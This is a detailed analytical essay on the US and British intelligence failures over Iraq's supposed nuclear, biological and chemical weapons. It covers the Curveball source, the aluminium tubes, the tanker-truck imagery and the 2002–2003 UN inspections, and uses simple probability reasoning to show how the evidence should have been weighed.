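Later evidence made the claim less likely. Ja'far told the ISG that Iraq had only two contacts with Niger's government after 1998. In one, Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican visited Niger to invite its president to Baghdad. In the other, a minister from Niger came to Iraq to discuss buying oil for cash, and the ISG found an oil contract that supports this account. Ja'far had reason to protect himself, but an Iraqi intelligence document from May 2001 gives his account some independent support. In it, Iraq's embassy in Nairobi reported that, because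 of the sanctions, it had turned down a Ugandan businessman who offered uranium, reportedly from the Congo.

The CIA told its director in June 2003 that it no longer had enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. Britain has not published the intelligence that Butler relied on, so outsiders cannot determine what the Iraqi visitors wanted in 1999, but nobody has produced good evidence of a purchase.

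### What the inspectors and the ISG found

UN inspections resumed in November 2002. By 7 March 2003, the IAEA had made 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites, and ElBaradei told the Security Council that it had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Satellite images had shown buildings that were new or rebuilt since 1998, and inspectors who visited them found no sign of nuclear work.

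The IAEA also brought in centrifuge manufacturing specialists to study the tubes. They reviewed Iraq's design documents, purchasing records and committee minutes, and learned that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. The engineers then changed the tolerances repeatedly as the project stalled and restarted. The specialists concluded that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them in one.

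The inspectors had evidence beyond the empty buildings they found. According to the IAEA, fewer than a third of Iraq's former centrifuge staff still worked for the company that had succeeded their old group, and Iraqi industry had deteriorated badly. Iraq's known uranium was still under IAEA seal. The inspectors might have missed a secret enrichment plant, but Iraq would also have needed people and material to run it.

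The IAEA began withdrawing its staff from Iraq on 17 March because war was imminent. It later estimated that it would have needed another two to three months to give the Security Council credible assurance that Iraq had not revived its nuclear programme, and said that some uncertainty would have remained even then.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group concluded in *Nuclear*, a volume of its main report, that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had decayed ever since. The group found no evidence that Iraq had designed a centrifuge around an 81 mm aluminium rotor. CIA analysts came to agree that the tubes were most likely for rockets, but by March 2005 the agency had still not published a corrected assessment.

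The agencies were closer to the truth about what Saddam wanted. In the late 1990s he had raised the pay of nuclear scientists and prevented them from leaving their jobs or the country. Two scientists had kept enrichment documents and equipment in the hope of resuming the work. Several senior Iraqis told the ISG they assumed he would restart the programme once the UN lifted its sanctions. But former officials said that Iraq could not have rebuilt it in the conditions of 2002, even if he had ordered it.

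## Iraq's biological weapons: the source called Curveball

Besides its claim about aluminium tubes, the NIE's most alarming claim was that Iraq had factories on lorries and railway wagons for making biological weapons. The tubes were real, but investigators later found no trace of the factories. Nearly everything the agencies thought they knew about the factories came from one Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, whom officials called Curveball. The CIA did not question him until March 2004, a year after the invasion.

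### From a refugee centre to Washington

*The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) recounts that Curveball arrived in Munich from North Africa in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that in 1995 Iraq had planned seven mobile plants, six on lorry trailers and one on a railway wagon, so that it could make biological agents while appearing to cooperate with UN inspectors. He said one plant had started production by July 1997, and that crews worked from Thursday night through Friday because the inspectors stayed away on the Muslim holy day. He also said an accident during a production run in 1998 had killed twelve technicians. These details come from *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants* (2003), a joint paper by the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency.

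Curveball's story fitted what American analysts already feared. Before the 1991 war, they had estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to making 30,165 litres. After inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had no reliable intelligence on whether production had resumed. The Iraq Survey Group later learned that two Iraqi officials had discussed a transportable plant in 1987, but that the head of bacteriological work had rejected the idea and Iraq had built an ordinary factory instead.

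Curveball spoke in English and Arabic, the BND wrote its reports in German, and the CIA worked from the DIA's English translations. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA's Defense HUMINT Service, which handles human sources, sent out almost 100 reports from him. Its officials did not try to check whether he was honest. They told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit", and that a source counted as validated if analysts believed the information.

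Analysts can judge from a translated report whether an account is consistent and technically possible, but not whether the source worked where he claims or why he is talking. Finding that out requires investigating the source himself, and the BND would not let Americans interview Curveball. It said that he refused to speak to Americans and that he spoke no English.

### Warnings from 2000 to 2002

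One American did meet Curveball before the war. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA saw him to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one, which would have supported his story of the accident. The result was inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English. His English mattered more than the hangover, because it showed that the BND had given a false reason for keeping Americans away from him, and the CIA depended on the BND for almost everything it knew about him.

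In early 2001 the BND reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. The same year, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images contradicted his story. He had said that one of the plants was at Djerf al-Nadaf, a site where Iraq cleaned seed for farmers, but the images showed a wall across the path he said the trailers took. American analysts discounted the contradiction because the rest of his account seemed plausible, and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites. They could have checked images from other dates to see whether the wall ever moved. The Iraq Survey Group later found that Iraq had built two-metre block walls around three sides of the building by 1997.

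In April 2002 another foreign service that received Curveball's reports told the CIA it was inclined to believe much of what he said because of its technical detail. But it had also found inconsistencies, and it wrote that some of his behaviour was "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators".

The BND may have had a stronger warning of its own. Curveball said in 2011, according to DefenceTalk, that he had retracted his story when the Germans confronted him with a denial from his former boss, and that they still took him seriously. He is an admitted liar, but this claim doesn't make him look more reliable as a source, and he had little to gain by inventing it.

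### The argument inside the CIA

In late September or early October 2002 Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, had lunch with a BND representative and asked for access to Curveball. According to Drumheller, the German replied, "You don't want to see him because he's crazy," and said that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, but that the BND would deny all this in public. George Tenet, the CIA's director, wrote in his memoir that the representative later denied using the word fabricator and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify. Even this milder warning was a good reason not to base a high-confidence judgement on Curveball.

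Drumheller says he passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agency had plenty of other evidence. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's clandestine service, and his deputy also said they had not known how much depended on Curveball. The officers with the most reason to doubt him therefore did not realise how important he was to the analysts, who had already relied on him in the NIE.

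The two groups argued their cases on 19 December, at a meeting called by an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director. Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, said that nobody had properly vetted Curveball. She said his information had improved while he needed help to settle in Germany, and that he had become less useful once he had his residence papers. An analyst from WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis, answered that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and confirmed by another source. The assistant regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case, and his summary of the meeting played down Henoch's doubts, though it mentioned that the BND might be lowering its opinion of Curveball.

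The next day the BND again refused access to Curveball, but agreed to let the United States use his information publicly if it protected him as a source. On 27 January 2003 the CIA's station in Germany cabled that no one had been able to verify his reporting, and urged headquarters to think very seriously before using it on such an important topic. Shortly afterwards, Drumheller's division told McLaughlin's assistant that it was not certain where Curveball was.

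Senior officials disagree about whether anyone warned McLaughlin and Tenet about Curveball. Drumheller says he told McLaughlin that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin exclaimed, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." He also says that Tenet called him to ask for a phone number on the night before Colin Powell's speech to the UN. Drumheller says he used the call to warn Tenet that the German reporting had problems, and that Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. McLaughlin and Tenet say they remember no such warnings. Both called it inconceivable that they would have let the information through if they had been warned.

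The evidence for Drumheller's conversation with McLaughlin is fairly good. Henoch and Pavitt both remember him describing it afterwards, and emails show that the doubts reached McLaughlin's office. McLaughlin recalls a passing remark about problems with Curveball and strong assurances from the WINPAC analyst. The evidence about Tenet consists of two men's conflicting memories of a telephone call. Prados finds both denials hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. The WMD Commission was more cautious, concluding that many people at the CIA knew of the doubts but expressed them less sharply in writing and at higher levels. It found no evidence that the agency's leaders passed the doubts to Powell.

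### Three other sources

The NIE attributed the claim about mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". The agencies had about a hundred reports from Curveball and one each from three other people.

One source was another asylum seeker. He was apparently the civil engineer who, according to the CIA, reported a facility carried on trucks at the Karbala ammunition depot. Satellite images showed no mobile equipment there, but analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding it from the satellites. In October 2003 the asylum seeker directly contradicted his report.

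Another source reported in 2002 that Iraq had built equipment on trailers and railway wagons to grow single-cell protein, a food or animal feed made from microbes. He admitted that the equipment could also produce biological weapons. Analysts had reason to take an interest, because Iraq had used a protein project to disguise its main biological weapons plant before 1991. But the source had described only dual-use equipment, and the Iraq Survey Group could not confirm his report.

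The remaining source came through the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. He said Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories to evade inspectors. A foreign service and the CIA soon judged him a fabricator, and Defense HUMINT issued a notice saying so in May 2002. But it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise that the report was his. In July they began using the report again, first in other assessments and then in the NIE.

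A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings at the CIA to check Powell's speech. He did not realise that some of the information discussed came from this source, and Powell used that information. In May 2003, the CIA and DIA still listed a defector from Iraq's intelligence service, apparently the same man, among the sources who backed Curveball.

The CIA later found no evidence that the INC had coached Curveball. But two fabricators can tell matching stories without contact if both know what their listeners suspect. An exile hoping to interest a Western intelligence service in the late 1990s could guess that it wanted to hear how Iraq was evading inspectors.

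Analysts also had physical evidence that seemed to confirm Curveball's account. Some buildings stood where he said they did, and American contractors had tested the design he described. McLaughlin's assistant listed this among the reasons to believe him, commenting "it works". Leitenberg later investigated what that comment meant. But a workable design shows only that somebody could build such a plant, and Curveball, a chemical engineer, might have devised one himself.

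Curveball's correct descriptions of the buildings were poor evidence too because, as Henoch pointed out, they showed only that he had been there. Suppose an honest insider would describe a building correctly 95% of the time, and a liar who had worked nearby would do so 90% of the time. Ten correct descriptions would then raise the odds that Curveball's story was true by a factor of only about 1.7. If an honest insider would describe trailers driving through a solid wall one time in twenty, and a liar one time in two, that single mistake would cut the odds by a factor of ten. The analysts gave too much weight to details that almost anyone from the site could have supplied, and they explained away the mistake that could have exposed him.

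Curveball's influence spread to chemical weapons, which he had claimed no inside knowledge of. One analyst told the WMD Commission that "much of the CW confidence was built on the BW confidence", meaning that belief in the biological weapons had made chemical weapons experts bolder. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* highlighted this remark.

### How the claim grew

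The agencies' wording became much firmer over three years:

| Date | Who made the claim | What they claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | US agencies, updating a 1999 estimate | New information "suggests" that Iraq has a large, concealed production capability |
| December 2000 | US agencies, in a special report | A single source "suggests" that Iraq has produced agents, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | WINPAC | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
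| September 2002 | Tenet, to Senate committees | "We know" that Iraq can make agents in mobile plants |
| October 2002 | US agencies, in the NIE | "High confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons and a bigger programme than before 1991 |
| February 2003 | Powell, to the UN Security Council | An eyewitness account "corroborated by other sources" |

The evidence did not improve nearly as much. Defense HUMINT had sent out most of Curveball's reports by the end of September 2001. Over the following year, the only new human reports on mobile plants were the fabricator's and the one about protein equipment.

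Some of the confidence came from the NIE's ambiguous description of Curveball as a defector whom the agencies "deemed credible". Analysts apparently meant that his information was technically plausible, but most readers would have thought that somebody had checked his honesty. The NIE also did not mention that no American could question him, or that the BND found him hard to manage.

The Germans later claimed that Washington had also changed his story. Five senior BND officials told the Los Angeles Times, for *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, that he had never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. The CIA described him as having managed one of the plants. But the officials had their service's reputation to protect, and their account is hard to reconcile with the WMD Commission's account of what he claimed about the accident. The transcripts of his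 interviews could settle the matter, but the BND refused to give them to the CIA.

Powell tried to keep weak claims out of his speech. From 29 January he and his staff spent days at CIA headquarters going through the intelligence item by item. On 5 February 2003 he held up a vial of powder before the Security Council, showed drawings of the mobile plants and described the accident that had reportedly killed twelve people. Nobody had told him about the doubts over Curveball or the fabrication notice on the INC source. His review depended on CIA officials to tell him which claims were weak, and the analysts who vouched for the mobile plants believed they existed.

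### The two trailers

In late April 2003 Kurdish forces captured a trailer in northern Iraq that carried a large metal vessel, a compressor, water tanks and gas cylinders. American troops found a similar one in early May at the al-Kindi research facility in Mosul, though looters had stripped parts of it. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *The search for WMD*, the British Ministry of Defence called the first trailer the "most promising find so far" and thought it closely matched the earlier intelligence.

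A team of engineers examined both trailers on 25 and 26 May. Their preliminary findings, dated 27 May, appear in the DIA's *Technical Engineering Exploitation of Iraqi Suspect BW-Associated Trailers* (2003). The engineers concluded that the equipment could not produce biological agents in its existing form. It did not filter the incoming air and water adequately, its temperature gauges did not reach inside the vessel, and an operator could not have monitored acidity or oxygen. It was better suited to a chemical reaction that gives off heat and a gas, which the compressor would pump into the cylinders. The engineers could not rule out that the gas was hydrogen, although some features seemed inconsistent with this.

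A day later the CIA and DIA published their own paper, which called the discoveries "the strongest evidence to date that Iraq was hiding a biological warfare program". The agencies relied heavily on Curveball, who had recognised the first trailer in photographs. Where its equipment did not match his account, they suggested that Iraq had improved the design. Preliminary tests for five common biological agents were negative, and the agencies wrote that they had expected this because Iraq had probably cleaned the vessel. Officials at al-Kindi said that the trailers made hydrogen for the weather balloons used by artillery units, but the agencies called this a "plausible cover story".

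With explanations like these, almost nothing about the trailers could have counted against the theory. The reasoning was also circular, as it had been at al-Shifa. The agencies used Curveball's description to identify the trailers as weapons plants, then treated the trailers as confirmation of his description.

An intelligence official told reporters that the trailers would do any job badly, and that "the Iraqis had a motivation to inefficiently produce a biological agent" but nothing else, as Fox News reported. He was assuming that a state under sanctions would always build sensible equipment for ordinary purposes. A hydrogen generator on wheels was also less strange than it sounded, since the US Army had its own, according to DefenceTalk. The State Department's INR objected within days to calling the trailers weapons plants, but the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, told reporters that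 there was now "proof positive", according to RFE/RL.

The Iraq Survey Group then brought in fermentation specialists. A vessel for growing a biological agent has to keep out other microbes, which would otherwise overrun the culture. The specialists listed eleven essential features, including sterile air, steam for sterilising and instruments to control the process. The Iraqi vessel had none of them, and adding ten of them would have required major rebuilding. Even a working fermenter of that size would have produced only about 100 litres of concentrated agent a week, too little to fill one missile warhead.

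The evidence for hydrogen was much better. Aluminium powder gives off hydrogen when it reacts with sodium hydroxide and water, and the specialists found the by-product, aluminium hydroxide, in the vessel. The trailer had spark-resistant lights and a lightning arrestor, which make sense around a flammable gas. Iraqis also supplied the original contract, test records and comments from the Republican Guard's artillery, which found the equipment too bulky and not rugged enough. The group thought papers this detailed would have been extremely hard to forge.

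Al-Kindi had listed a hydrogen production station in its December 2002 declaration to UN inspectors, though the CIA and DIA had cited Iraq's failure to declare the equipment as a reason for suspicion. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen and could not have been part of a biological weapons programme.

### Withdrawal and admission

Investigators also checked Curveball's story in Iraq. At Djerf al-Nadaf they found continuous metal walls where he had described entrances for vehicles. At another site the doorways were too low for the trailers. The Iraq Survey Group interviewed more than sixty people who might have known about the programme. Some were evasive, but none supported his claims. His supposed fellow designers had never heard of him. His supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the programme began there.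 Travel records showed that he was abroad during the fatal accident he said he had witnessed.

By the end of October 2003 the WINPAC analysts who had done much of this work had told the head of the Iraq Survey Group that Curveball's reports were "all false". Their managers were slow to agree. According to the Los Angeles Times, one analyst who argued that Curveball had lied was accused of "making waves" and had to leave the office. The CIA's inspector general later found that managers had wanted to wait for the Iraq Survey Group to finish and were still trying to arrange an interview with Curveball. Wanting to interview him was reasonable, but the agency had accepted his story without meeting him and was now setting a higher standard for rejecting it.

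When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004 (May, according to the Los Angeles Times), he could not explain the wall at Djerf al-Nadaf. The agency concluded that he had invented his story, probably to get permanent asylum.

In an interview with the Guardian in February 2011, Curveball publicly admitted for the first time that he had lied. "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime," he said, in remarks that Fox News carried, and he was proud of it. He also hedged: "Maybe I was right, maybe I was not right." The next year he told the BBC that he had made up all the crucial evidence, according to RNZ's *US source admits lying over Iraq's WMDs* (2012). Toppling a dictator is a more flattering motive than getting residence papers, but the CIA's explanation, that he wanted the papers, better explains why he cooperated less once he had them, though he may have had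 both motives.

The CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled all of Curveball's reports in May 2004, fourteen months after the invasion began. Valerie Plame Wilson, a former CIA officer whom Prados quotes, dates the formal "burn notice" on him to June. The other asylum seeker had taken back his story in October 2003, but nobody had recalled or corrected his report by March 2005, when the WMD Commission reported.

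## Iraq's chemical stockpiles and the inspections that found none

Curveball's stories made the CIA's chemical weapons analysts more confident, but the analysts also had their own evidence. UN records suggested that Iraq had never accounted for everything it made before 1991, and satellites had photographed suspicious tanker trucks at ammunition depots. The analysts inferred from this that Iraq probably held 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent and was making more. UN inspectors then searched the country for nearly four months and found no such stockpile.

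### Gaps in the records

Iraq declared that it had held 127,941 chemical munitions, filled and empty, in January 1991, according to a table in a report by the Australian Parliament. UN inspectors supervised the destruction of many of them. Iraq said that it had destroyed many others by itself in the summer of 1991. The most detailed list of what inspectors still could not verify is UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document of 173 pages dated 6 March 2003. These are some of its main gaps:

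| Item | Iraq's account | Reason for doubt | Possible amount missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical bombs | Its air force dropped about 19,500 in the war with Iran | An air force document put the number at about 13,000 | About 6,500 bombs, holding some 1,000 tonnes of agent |
| VX | It made 3.9 tonnes, which spoiled and which it then destroyed | Large amounts of the precursors were missing | Experts thought Iraq could have made 50 to 100 tonnes |
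| Anthrax | It made 8,445 litres and destroyed what was left in 1991 | It had the equipment and nutrients to make far more | About 10,000 litres |
| Mustard gas shells | Its earlier figures were approximations | The totals did not add up | About 550 shells |

A UN inspector found the air force document in a safe in 1998, but Iraqi minders took it from her, according to Blix's January 2003 report to the Security Council, which The Independent reprinted. American analysts had treated Iraq's refusal to give up the document as a sign that it was incriminating. Iraq later handed it over and said that the officer who compiled it in 1995 had no figures for three air bases, whose records were lost when the bases were occupied in 1991. The missing figures would explain the whole gap only if those three bases had dropped a third of all the bombs, which is possible if they did much of the chemical bombing.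 UNMOVIC was still reviewing the explanation days before the war.

Iraq had lied about VX for years, admitting only to laboratory quantities until 1995. Inspectors also found a VX stabiliser spread over a wide area, in far larger amounts than Iraq said it had used. But the estimate of 50 to 100 tonnes was a judgement about what Iraq *could* have made, and the experts called the quality uncertain. Iraq's quickest method produced VX that had to be used within about one to eight weeks, so any VX made this way would have been useless long before 2003. A better method could produce VX that would keep, but Iraqi researchers wrote that their factories lacked the technology, and UNMOVIC doubted that Iraq had made much with it before the 1991 war.

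UNMOVIC's strongest argument concerned anthrax. Inspectors had found traces of it at a vaccine plant where Iraq denied making any. A scientist there said the plant's fermenters had been running in early January 1991, after the date when Iraq claimed production had stopped. UNMOVIC calculated that this plant and the main one could have made about 7,000 litres in two weeks, using about 140 kg of yeast extract. Iraq had reported 167 kg as lost or stolen. UNMOVIC also had information that Iraq had moved its anthrax out of the main plant before the Gulf War. Iraq claimed to have brought the anthrax back and destroyed it in the summer of 1991, but UNMOVIC thought this unlikely because UN inspectors might have arrived at any time. It concluded there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres had escaped destruction and might still exist.

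The last step is the weakest. UNMOVIC had good reasons to think Iraq was lying about how much anthrax it had made and about where and when it had destroyed it, but Iraq could have lied about the place and date and still have destroyed all of it. UNMOVIC allowed for this when it asked for proof of any destruction later than Iraq had declared.

### From "not accounted for" to "still held"

A gap in the records meant that Iraq had a usable stockpile only if Iraq had made the missing agent and the agent had survived both the 1991 bombing and Iraq's own efforts to destroy it. The agent also had to still work in 2003, and somebody in the regime had to know where it was.

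Much of any remaining stockpile would have been too old to use. Iraq's sarin usually fell below 40% purity within 3 to 12 months, and its nerve agent rockets sometimes leaked. Mustard gas lasted much better, and UNMOVIC found that some of it was still very pure after more than 12 years. The 550 missing mustard shells were therefore a more serious concern than their number suggests, though they were less than 1% of the about 70,000 that Iraq had filled. Some of the other gaps involved fewer weapons. For example, UN inspectors accounted for 1,233 of the 1,243 mustard bombs of one size that Iraq declared.

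A country that had disarmed might have had records as bad as Iraq's. Iraq had fought Iran for eight years, lost a war in 1991 and then destroyed weapons in a hurry with no inspectors watching. It gave inspectors handwritten notes of spoken orders to destroy any evidence of VX. If the notes were genuine, officials trying to hide the old programme had also destroyed papers that could later have shown it was over. Suppose 95% of states that kept their weapons would have gaps like these in their records, compared with 80% of states that destroyed their weapons this way. Finding the gaps would then raise the probability that Iraq had kept weapons from 50% to only 54%.

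In June 2003 Blix said it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that something existed just because Iraq could not account for it, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003). American agencies had been less careful, relying on Iraq's record without new evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* quotes their 1999 assessment to Congress, which said they had no direct evidence that Iraq had restarted its programmes, but that "given its past behavior" such activity "must be regarded as likely".

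### The tanker trucks

Through 2001 the agencies still said they had no evidence that Iraq was producing chemical weapons on a large scale. They changed their minds mainly because of satellite photographs. From March 2002, analysts saw trucks moving material in and out of ammunition depots and other suspect sites. At about eleven sites they noticed signs they associated with chemical weapons. The most important sign was the "Samarra-type" truck, a distinctive tanker that had regularly accompanied Iraqi chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. Analysts also saw what looked like members of the Special Republican Guard, which they thought protected banned weapons. At one site someone had scraped the topsoil, possibly to remove traces.

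The analysts knew that chemical weapons had often travelled with these tankers, but not how often the tankers appeared without them. Suppose a tanker accompanies 90% of chemical shipments. If it also accompanies 10% of ordinary shipments, it is 9 times as likely to appear with a chemical shipment as with an ordinary one. If it accompanies 60% of ordinary shipments, because depots need water and fire protection whatever they store, it is only 1.5 times as likely. Analysts can estimate the 90% from past chemical shipments, but they have to study ordinary depots to estimate the other figure.

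The WMD Commission also concluded that analysts may have mistaken an increase in American satellite photographs for an increase in Iraqi activity. In 2001 and 2002 the United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites. It expanded coverage again in March 2002, the same month analysts began to see more trucks. Many of the analysts did not know about the change.

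Suppose the tankers are visible in 5% of photographs of Iraqi depots. If satellites take 200 photographs one year and 500 the next, analysts will see tankers about 10 times in the first year and 25 times in the second, although nothing has changed on the ground. They need to compare sightings per photograph, and only at places that satellites were already watching. They could not do this at the Al Musayyib barracks, one of the most important sites in their case. Satellites had not photographed the barracks regularly, because nobody had linked the site to chemical or biological weapons before.

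After the war, American imagery analysts re-examined Al Musayyib using interviews with its former commanders and concluded that the trucks had been doing ordinary maintenance and supply work. The scraped soil could also have been routine, and one Iraqi said the supposed special guards were men doing odd jobs around the depot. The Iraq Survey Group investigated all eleven sites and searched the two with the strongest signs in depth, but found no chemical munitions at either.

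### How the analysts arrived at 500 tonnes

In 1999 the agencies estimated that Iraq held between 10 and 100 tonnes of chemical agent and could make another 200 from missing precursors. This estimate already depended on the accounting gaps. The NIE of October 2002 raised the range to between 100 and 500 tonnes. The analysts based the top figure on how much Iraq had held before the 1991 war and how much it could deliver with its remaining weapons. Those are reasons to think Iraq had no more than 500 tonnes, but they do not show that it had close to that amount. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that no intelligence report had indicated a stockpile of this size.

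The NIE added that Iraq had made "much of it" in the past year. It based this claim on the trucks, using the layered reasoning that the WMD Commission criticised. The claim was also hard to reconcile with another in *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]*, that Iraq had secretly bought enough chemicals and equipment for "limited" production hidden in its civilian industry. An industry capable only of limited production would have had trouble making much of a stockpile of several hundred tonnes in one year.

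The agencies had reports from people as well as photographs, but they rated none of these reports highly reliable and only six moderately reliable. One source described a factory making castor oil for sarin. Castor beans can yield ricin, but not sarin. The analysts noticed the mistake and decided that the source must have meant a factory that could make both. The Iraqi chemist who had offered his story to several intelligence services claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. The analysts thought this absurd, but they still accepted his claim that Iraq had learned to stabilise VX. Errors that analysts can catch should make them trust a source less on claims they cannot check, but these analysts corrected or discarded the bad parts of each report, which made their sources look better than they were.

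U.S. analysts also misread Iraq's chlorine plants. The National Intelligence Estimate suggested that Iraq was expanding them for weapons, on the grounds that permitted imports already met its civilian needs. The Iraq Survey Group later learned that chlorine was short across the country and that corroded equipment was limiting production.

In November 2002 the agencies again admitted that they had "almost no information" on the size, composition or location of the stockpile. Yet in January 2003 they stated in another estimate that Iraq had 100 to 500 tonnes of agent, omitting the word "probably" that they had used in the NIE.

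### What the inspectors found

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, after almost four years away, and left on 18 March 2003. In that time UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the IAEA made 237 at 148 sites, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. UN teams had never before inspected 88 of UNMOVIC's sites or 27 of the IAEA's. The IAEA (2003) reported that its staff had entered more than 1,600 buildings, mostly without warning.

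Less than a tenth of the sites that UNMOVIC visited came from American or British intelligence tips. The British government gave UNMOVIC about 30 pieces of intelligence on 19 sites. The inspectors visited seven of them, looked at part of another and used ground-penetrating radar at one more, according to the Iraq Inquiry. Blix later said that his teams had checked around three dozen sites where American or British intelligence thought there were weapons, and had found no evidence of any (Christian Science Monitor, *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information*). In early 2003 he said that he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors.

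The most important violation UNMOVIC confirmed was the Al Samoud 2 missile, which Iraq had tested to 183 km, beyond the UN's 150 km limit. Iraq began destroying the missiles on 1 March and had destroyed 72 of them, under supervision, by the time the inspectors left. The inspectors also found 231 illegally imported missile engines and had Iraq destroy two chambers for casting large rocket motors. These finds show that inspectors could find and stop real violations, but they are weaker evidence that inspectors could have found a hidden stockpile, because Iraq had declared much of its missile work.

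Inspectors found very little chemical weapons material. They discovered 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons, and Iraq reported four more. Iraq said it had overlooked the warheads since 1991. One contained a liquid that proved to be contaminated water, consistent with use in trials. The inspectors also found between half a litre and a litre of a mustard gas precursor, and destroyed 14 old mustard shells that their predecessors had located in 1997.

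Iraq said that in 1991, at a firing range, it had destroyed and buried 157 bombs built for biological agents. Iraqi workers excavated the site while UNMOVIC inspectors watched, and the remains they recovered, added to those found by earlier inspectors, accounted for 128 of the bombs. UNMOVIC (2003) later confirmed that liquid from two of them contained anthrax DNA. The remains were good evidence that Iraq had filled such bombs and destroyed most of them, but they did not show how much anthrax Iraq had made in all, which was the larger question.

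UNMOVIC also looked into reports of underground factories, including one beneath a Baghdad hospital. It found no underground site of interest and no mobile plants. In its plan for further work, submitted on 19 March, UNMOVIC said that inspections had detected no banned activities from 1998 to 2002, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Good access, poor answers

Blix and ElBaradei reported to the Security Council several times during the winter. Each time, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003), they said that Iraq was cooperating well on process, which meant letting inspectors into buildings, but had not provided substantive evidence of disarmament. To do that, Iraq had to answer their questions about what had happened to the old weapons.

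Iraq could have cooperated better in some obvious ways. It listed fewer than 132 experts from its entire chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC had records of more than 325 at a single establishment. Inspectors asked for private interviews with 54 scientists and got 14. Iraq did not properly identify the suppliers of almost 500 imports of missile parts, often writing only that they came from the "local market". Inspectors also found a large drone that Iraq had not declared.

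In the last weeks of the inspections, Iraq became more helpful. It proposed ways to measure the VX and anthrax it had destroyed, and handed over more documents and names. The inspectors left before they could interview the people involved in destroying the anthrax.

Supporters and opponents of an invasion could both use this record. Iraq could have let inspectors in because it had no weapons or because it had already moved them. It could have left questions unanswered because its records no longer existed, or withheld names because witnesses might reveal hidden weapons. But missing records do not explain why a disarmed Iraq would obstruct private interviews, so the obstruction was some evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

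According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix recalled telling Tony Blair, the British prime minister, in February that he "tended to think" Iraq was still hiding weapons, but that he needed evidence. He also said that only three of the sites his teams had visited because of intelligence had produced any result, and that perhaps there were not many weapons after all. He warned that it would be "paradoxical and absurd" for 250,000 soldiers to invade and find very little. Blair replied that the intelligence was clear.

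### How much an empty search should change a belief

Blix's doubts and Blair's confidence can be compared with a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability that weapons exist before a search, and *d* the chance that the search would find them if they do. If the search finds nothing, and the searchers would not mistake something innocent for a weapon, the new probability is

*p* × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *p* × *d*)

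Suppose an official is 90% sure that Iraq has chemical weapons. If inspections had an 80% chance of finding any weapons that existed, an empty search should lower the official's confidence to 64%. If the chance was only 10%, confidence should fall only to 89%. Two people who start with the same belief can therefore reasonably disagree after the same empty search if they already disagreed about how likely the inspections were to find any weapons.

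The value of *d* also depends on what the inspectors are looking for. A few hundred old shells could be buried almost anywhere in a country the size of Iraq. The NIE described a much larger stockpile of hundreds of tonnes of agent, much of it newly made and already moving through the army's depots. Such a stockpile would need factories, guards, drivers and storage. The empty search should therefore have lowered confidence in the NIE's claim much more than in the vaguer claim that Iraq had kept something.

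The intelligence tips are a useful test because they pointed to places where analysts expected weapons. Suppose that, if Iraq had weapons, each of 36 tips had only a one-in-twenty chance of leading inspectors to them, independently of the others. There would then be a 16% chance of all 36 failing even if Iraq had weapons. An official who was initially 90% confident that Iraq had them should have dropped to 59% after the tips failed. The drop should perhaps have been smaller, because several tips may have come from the same source and Iraq had months to empty suspect sites before inspectors arrived. But the failures were also a reason to trust the tips' sources less, and if the official's initial confidence depended on those sources, that would justify a larger drop.

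Some officials discounted the searches in advance. In December 2002 the CIA reported that US intelligence agencies had "low confidence" in their ability to monitor Iraq's chemical programme, and blamed Iraq's success at deception. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, advised on 17 February 2003 that inspections might never produce conclusive physical evidence. These officials had some reason for doubt, because Iraq had disguised its main biological weapons factory until 1995.

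If officials assume that concealment is perfect, *d* is zero and the formula gives *p*. An official who was 90% sure before inspections began would still be 90% sure after a thousand of them had found nothing.

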